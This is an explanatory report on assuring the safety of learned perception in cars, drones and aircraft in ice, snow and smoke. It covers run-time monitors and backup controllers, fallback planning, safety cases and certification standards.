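A backup controller that only brakes needs no camera once it has control, but the monitor still has to detect when to activate it. If ice on the camera window hides a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same camera calculates that the road is clear and never switches to the backup. A backup that pulls over needs sensors throughout the maneuver because it has to find the shoulder. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so its guarantee does not cover a blinded sensor.

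Adding another copy of the same computer or program doesn't solve this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies can share faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensor types. It applies the Simplex idea to perception rather than control, and lets the learned and safety systems cooperate.

In the taxiing system, GPS continues to work when snow covers the centreline, but the line-finding monitor would probably fail along with the network because both use the camera. If GPS also fails, the aircraft can estimate its position from measured accelerations, but the error grows with the square of time. For example, a constant sensor error of 0.01 m/s² leads to a position error of 8 metres after 40 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat 8 metres from the centreline as the edge of the taxiway, so the aircraft would have to stop well before 40 seconds have passed.

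GPS and accelerometers show only where the vehicle is, so they can't detect a person or another aircraft on the taxiway. Radar can help detect them, even in smoke, but it is weakest at detecting pedestrians. There is good evidence that different sensors fail in different conditions, but much less evidence on whether any affordable combination can trigger a backup controller in time in freezing rain.

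Cofer raises the more basic question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network itself. They clearly can for an altitude limit, because the monitor only compares two numbers. They may not be able to for detecting a pedestrian in snow, because developers needed a neural network to do that task in the first place.

### When stopping is dangerous

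Run-time assurance usually ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. For a car this is normally a stop, and for a drone a landing. Proving that the vehicle is safe requires a final set of states in which it can remain safely for as long as necessary. Under the equations of motion, a stopped car meets this requirement because its speed stays at zero, but those equations don't include hazards such as rising water, an approaching fire or a lorry coming from behind.

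Suppose a car stops in its lane because smoke has cut visibility to 60 metres. A driver following at 55 mph on a dry road needs about 81 metres to stop, allowing 1.5 seconds to react, and hits the stopped car at 38 mph. Pulling off the road removes that danger, but the fire could still reach the car. If the wind drives the fire forward at 6 km/h, it covers a kilometre in ten minutes.

A drone with iced rotors may not be able to land safely. In the wind-tunnel tests described earlier, icing from small droplets cut a propeller's thrust by 25% in one minute. If thrust keeps falling at that rate, a drone that starts with twice the thrust it needs to hover can no longer stay up after two minutes. Descending from 100 metres at 2 metres a second takes 50 seconds, so the backup controller has to start the landing within 70 seconds of the first ice.

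With medium-sized droplets, the propeller lost all its thrust in a minute. If thrust fell steadily, the drone would have only 30 seconds before it could no longer hover, so at 100 metres it would be outside its recoverable states as soon as icing began. These estimates are rough because the tunnel propeller ran at a fixed speed in a strong airflow, but they show that a landing that is safe in dry air can become impossible while the drone is still flying normally.

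#### Remote assistance

A person at a control centre could tell a stopped car which way to leave. This remote assistant may have a map of the fire and reports from other vehicles, but the images from the car's cameras would be as smoky for the assistant as for the network. Remote help is too slow for an emergency on the road, since a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres during a one-second delay.

Bad weather also produces many requests at once. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 100 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, so about three assistants are busy at any time. If a storm stops 300 cars together, ten assistants need an hour to deal with them all. Fires and ice storms can also bring down the power and phone networks that the connection depends on.

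*AI/ML Assurance*, by Brat, Ellis and Brandt, says that NASA's goals for 2022 included draft evidence and recommendations on the robustness of remote operation as a backup plan. A robotaxi company could test this by measuring response times on the day of a major storm, because an annual average would hide the delays.

#### Planning an escape route in advance

A vehicle can also avoid places where it could not safely stop or leave. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds this into the route planner. At every step, the planner plans a normal path and a fallback path together, and changes the normal path if it would make the fallback impossible. In simulations of an aircraft coming in to land, the fallback was to abandon the landing and fly into open space.

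*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) uses a similar rule for groups of aircraft in cities. Each planned trajectory includes a time at which the aircraft would switch to its backup controller, which must bring it to a set of states where it can remain safely. The equivalent for a car near a wildfire would be to enter a valley road only if it could still turn round or reach the far end in thicker smoke.

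The 2023 planner uses conformal prediction to set its alarm, so it also needs a minimum number of recorded cases. Keeping the probability of a missed alarm below 1% requires at least 100 recorded failures. With fewer, the planner always triggers the fallback.

Evidence from real aircraft is starting to appear. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flights in which software on small drones assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres in response. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system demonstrated by Collins and Boeing. A neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route, and a selector predicts where both would lead and chooses between them. The test cases included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm cell. The storm cell was a region to fly around, but an escape route is harder to guarantee once the vehicle is inside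 the storm, because ice or smoke may impair the backup route as well as the original one.

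## Safety cases and certification rules

A company preparing its robotaxis for ice might have chamber tests, track tests, a braking proof, an icing alarm and a backup controller. Each supports a different claim, and none shows by itself that a passenger is safe when rain starts to freeze. A safety case combines them into one argument, which an assessor or regulator can accept or reject.

### The parts of a safety case

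Engineers begin with a claim about the whole system and state the roads, weather and other conditions it applies to. They divide the claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They explain why the subclaims are enough to establish the main claim, and list their assumptions. Many teams draw the result as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, a format that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

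Assessors test the argument by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of it. Suppose a developer claims that a car always detects ice on its camera window, and cites 300 runs in a cold chamber without a miss. A single missed case of ice on the road would contradict the claim. A faulty thermometer in the chamber would weaken the evidence. The chamber's ice may also differ from natural glaze, which is harder to notice because all 300 results could be correct and still be weak evidence of how the car performs on the road.

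### A small case for freezing rain during a trip

The claim is that a driverless version of the pedestrian-braking car is acceptably safe if freezing rain begins during a trip. Freezing rain is outside the car's ODD, and the operator does not start trips when forecasters expect it. The case therefore covers the time from the first freezing drops until the car and its passengers are out of danger. All the figures are invented.

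"Acceptably safe" needs a definition. Suppose a company's cars are caught in freezing rain once per million miles. The company allows one serious crash per 100 million miles overall, and a tenth of that rate for crashes in freezing rain. A car may then have a serious crash in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this from the driving record alone would take about 3,000 encounters without such a crash, or 3 billion miles, so the company has to combine evidence about separate parts of the problem.

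| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises freezing rain within a minute | Chamber tests of the window check; past alarms compared with roadside weather stations | Chamber ice resembles natural glaze | A bridge ahead freezes before the road under the car |
| Until then, it drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can observe | Braking proof; tests on a frozen track | Friction of at least 0.1 and a clear view of 60 metres | The track was flat, but the service area has hills |
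| It detects people and vehicles while ice builds up | Tests of heated windows; radar as a second source | Ice does not impair camera and radar together | Slush covers both; there are too few recordings to set an error bound |
| It reaches a safe stopping place within three minutes | Route checks; track tests of the backup controller | A suitable place is always in range | Other stopped cars have filled the nearest places |
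| Car and passengers stay safe until help arrives | Response times in past winter storms | The phone network keeps working | Ice brings down power lines and phone masts |

The doubt about hills is serious because a downhill slope lowers the speed from which the car can stop in time. On a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car can stop within 60 metres from 24 mph. With the same friction, a 5% downhill gradient halves the available deceleration, so the car can stop within that distance only from 17 mph or less. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity cancels the braking force and the car cannot stop from any speed.

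The company could respond by limiting the car to 20 mph in any rain near freezing and keeping it off roads steeper than 3%. But the car would then cover only 1 mile in three minutes instead of 1.2, and it would have fewer roads to choose from. So the company would have to recheck the claim about stopping places, which had seemed unrelated.

The safety case would still require judgement even with better tests. Somebody chose to allow these encounters a tenth of the crash budget. Somebody also has to decide whether chamber ice is close enough to natural glaze and whether the five subclaims are complete. Measuring the ice on a parked car in one or two real storms would help with the first decision but not settle it. The subclaims don't cover, for example, a passenger who gets out of the stopped car, slips and falls in front of another vehicle. No rule determines when the company may stop looking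 for such gaps.

### Why confidence in subclaims does not multiply

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims. Multiplying gives 0.95⁵, or 77%, as the confidence that all five are true, but this is correct only if the doubts are independent. The joint confidence could be as high as 95% if one mistake would defeat all five, and it would be 75% if no two could fail together.

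Multiplying doubts is more dangerous when two pieces of evidence support the same subclaim. A 10% doubt about the chamber tests and a 10% doubt about a simulator multiply to only 1%. But if the simulator relies on measurements from the same chamber, the combined doubt might still be close to 10%.

The product also depends on how the engineers draw the tree. If they split the same argument into ten subclaims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the product falls to about 60%, although nothing about the car has changed. The product also doesn't account for the possibility that every subclaim is true but the list is incomplete.

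Even a correct joint confidence measures how sure an assessor is of the argument, not how often the car will crash. Being 77% sure of the argument does not mean that the car will crash in 23% of encounters, so the figure cannot be compared with the limit of one in 1,000.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ too much in strength to be combined into a single score, and that a safety case should instead show what each kind of evidence depends on.

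### Road standards and approval

Three documents guide developers of automated cars, and all are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the international standard on the safety of the intended function. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as glaze on a camera window, that could cause dangerous behaviour. They then improve the car or restrict its use, and test for conditions they had not anticipated. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

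ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and the older ISO 26262 to components that use AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned component and its data, an assurance argument, and monitoring after release. ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs.

UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the whole automated vehicle and requires a safety case. It lists many topics, including weather, that the developer must address or justify omitting. It also calls for independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

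In the United States, a manufacturer certifies its own cars against the federal safety standards and needs no federal approval before selling them. Those standards contain no general test of how well an automated car drives. NHTSA acts mainly after a defect appears, as in Waymo's flood recall. States can add requirements. California's 2018 rules for driverless services required applicants to list conditions, such as snow, fog and black ice, in which their cars could not operate reliably.

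The European Union requires approval in advance. Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the ODD, including limits on precipitation, and the vehicle must recognise when it reaches those limits and respond safely. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management and has the vehicle tested. The regulation was written for vehicle types produced in small numbers.

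Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation must describe where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself. The government plans to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to have the full regime in place in the second half of 2027. The comparison with human drivers is hard to apply to freezing rain, because a careful driver might stay at home, while an automated car may already be on the road with a passenger.

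None of the three regimes requires an automated car to pass a standard freezing-rain test. The weather evidence therefore depends largely on what the manufacturer includes in its ODD and how closely an assessor examines its limits.

### Aviation and learning assurance

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic effects to level E for none. Developers of conventional software must show, among other things, that their tests have exercised the code thoroughly. This check is useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

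EASA has responded with learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data it was not trained on, and tolerate disturbances.

#### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design steps going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

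1. Engineers write the system's requirements and assign some of them to the learned component.
2. They collect and label data to match, in separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose performance measures and candidate networks, train them and select the best.
4. They evaluate that network on the test data, estimate how it will perform on new data and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
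5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it has kept its performance.
6. They check independently that the data were complete and correctly used, then verify the whole system.

Weather affects assurance mainly through the requirements and the data. If the requirements include freezing rain but the data do not, the independent check should find the gap. If both omit it, the check can pass because the data match the requirements. Cima and colleagues also treat a run-time check for unfamiliar inputs as essential.

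Werner and colleagues explain that EASA sets objectives for the learned component's ODD, which also guides data selection. Applicants therefore have to justify their own limits for smoke or for ice on a camera, whereas the icing rules for large aeroplanes specify drop sizes and water content.

#### The European proposal

EASA is slowly turning its guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The agency expects evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain. It advises aviation authorities to ask whether that evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how an operator would detect drifting data or falling performance after approval.

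The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

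Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems initially and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's earlier guidance already excluded learned components at levels A and B. EASA is therefore not ready to approve a network whose failure in snow could cause a catastrophic accident.

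#### The joint industry standard

The European body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE are writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It uses a similar W-shaped process and treats each learned model, together with the software that prepares its inputs and outputs, as a separate unit to verify. This could let a manufacturer prepare one set of evidence for both European and US regulators.

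The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December, with worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

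#### FAA practice

The FAA has started with individual applications, beginning with non-critical functions and with networks that do not change once in service. It uses existing procedures where it can and settles new questions in issue papers, which record what evidence it will accept for a particular project.

Collins Aerospace, for example, built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. The function is at level D because a pilot decides whether to take the advice. The project is a useful precedent for certification paperwork, but the network doesn't use a camera or have to recognise obstacles in bad weather.

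The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants applicants to address six characteristics of the trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. "Behaviour" includes the model's outputs for inputs outside the ODD. If a camera system's ODD excludes freezing rain, the applicant might still have to test what the network does with an iced lens.

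### The FAA's runway-alignment study

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) at General Electric tried to build a safety argument for a more dangerous function, automatically steering a hypothetical aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed design assurance level A. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy.

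Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate perception units. In each unit, an input filter rejects unusual images, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the rest. A flight-management computer compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The researchers used an existing network and images from a flight simulator. The network's developers had reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels so that a formal verifier could handle the network. The training set contained 179,327 images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days at one airport, and none showed snow or ice.

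Lighting alone had a large effect. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. One trained on all four lighting conditions scored 2.7 to 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. The score combines squared errors in position and heading, so it cannot be converted directly into metres from the centreline.

#### The three properties

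The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have all three:

- **Intent** means that the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the system should do. For a network, the training data must also suit the foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Correctness** means that the product meets those requirements under those conditions. Engineers test both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft, using data that the development team has not used.
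- **Innocuity** means that anything in the product beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because engineers cannot divide a network into parts and trace each to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead require the applicant to identify every way the component could contribute to an accident, and to mitigate each with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. They count a network's ordinary errors as failures, even when it performs as well as expected.

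For example, the network's training data must include "all known non-adversarial" input variations that could affect its output. The flight-management computer must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

#### What the study leaves open

Paul and colleagues consider the results promising, and the study connects a property of the network to a runway accident in a form that others can criticise. It sets out what an applicant would need to show but does not supply that evidence for the example system. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove that an applicant has identified every failure.

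Snow exposes weaknesses in the example. A requirement to include all known variations does not cover conditions the developers have not thought of. If snow hides the centreline, three networks trained on the same data might agree on the same wrong position, and the computer would not report a failure. If the filters reject every image, the aircraft loses its steering data just after landing, and the study rates that loss as catastrophic too.

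Paul and colleagues end their study with questions that must also be answered in earlier parts of a safety argument: how to define an unusual image so that a filter can reject it, how to measure a network's failure probability, how to test whether data represent complex conditions, and how to detect failures during operation. They also ask whether safety arguments could include some explanation of how a network works.

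### Updating a safety case from operating data

A safety argument that was sound at approval can become outdated when the software, the sensors or the climate of the service area changes. DARPA's continual assurance is one response. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to reconsider the claim.

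In the freezing-rain case, the company could compare the time of each alarm with reports from roadside weather stations. If it expects at most 1% of alarms to take longer than a minute, it should see no more than about two late alarms in a winter with 200 encounters. Ten would suggest a rate nearer 5%, and the company could then raise the temperature at which it suspends trips while it investigates. If all ten came from one storm, they would be weaker evidence about the overall rate but would still point to a condition worth studying.

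Operating data can weaken the evidence for a safety claim even when no accident has occurred. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a distribution shift that leaves the system safe but invalidates the measurements used to set an alarm threshold. The claim that relied on those measurements then needs new evidence.

They also hope to limit the work after each update by replacing only the evidence about the new component, as long as that component still meets the same written contract with the rest of the system. For weather, this could still be a lot of work, because one detector's limits in artificial weather proved a poor guide to another's. A company that replaced its detector would have to measure the limits again.

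#### A research agenda for foundation models

The October 2026 proposal by Zheng and colleagues covers machines that contain foundation models, which are large, general-purpose networks such as those that process language and images together. It is a research agenda and contains no experiment showing that the complete arrangement works. No authority has approved a vehicle based on it.

The proposal would keep the foundation model from controlling the vehicle directly. The model would help turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties that other software can check. If ice distorted the image, the perception software should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of a confident description of an empty road. The Simplex monitor could then switch to the backup.

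Foundation models could also help engineers build the safety case by proposing requirements, tests and proofs, which independent tools would then check. TARGET already converts traffic regulations into simulated test scenarios, and SAFE does the same with accident reports. Reports of crashes on ice would be an obvious source of winter tests, but the simulator would still have to model the ice correctly.

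The agenda leaves largely unsolved the problem of ensuring that the software's description of a scene matches the actual scene. If the perception software omits a pedestrian, every later check can be correct for the described scene and still miss the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on how to preserve meaning and uncertainty when software converts sensor data into objects. They propose starting with small tasks whose results a program can check, then combining them, and only later seeking certification for a complete vehicle.

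### The dispute over safety cases

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known evidence is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Fuel ignited after the aircraft refuelled in the air. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the analysis had missed the danger, and that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by assuming that hundreds of millions of miles on dry roads show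 its cars are safe on ice.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases". His review is therefore good evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but weaker evidence that another method would have done better.

Critics also object that a team can follow process rules, documenting every dataset and completing every step of the W, without learning how often its network misses a pedestrian in freezing rain. The FAA has a similar concern about ED-324. Defenders can cite the good record of conventional airliner software, which manufacturers develop under strict process rules, but those rules mainly catch code that departs from its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified,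 but a sensor was giving it false data. Learned perception depends even more on the quality of its specification, because the data serve as part of that specification.

Defenders of safety cases answer that other people can challenge an assumption once it is written down. SMIRK's safety case, for example, excludes heavy snowfall. A stated assumption also helped the perception-contract researchers explain their 12 remaining failures, although it did not prevent those failures.

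Neither side has much direct evidence about accident rates. Industries that adopted safety cases, such as British offshore oil after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, changed their inspections, equipment and management at about the same time, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a safety case can include measured error rates and a list of attempts to prove it wrong. For the freezing-rain case, the company could pay an independent team to look for roads, storms and sensor positions that make each subclaim false, and publish the findings. Monitoring would then check the assumptions a fleet can measure, such as the delay before an alarm. It would work less well for missed pedestrians, because a car that passes someone without detecting them may record an empty road.
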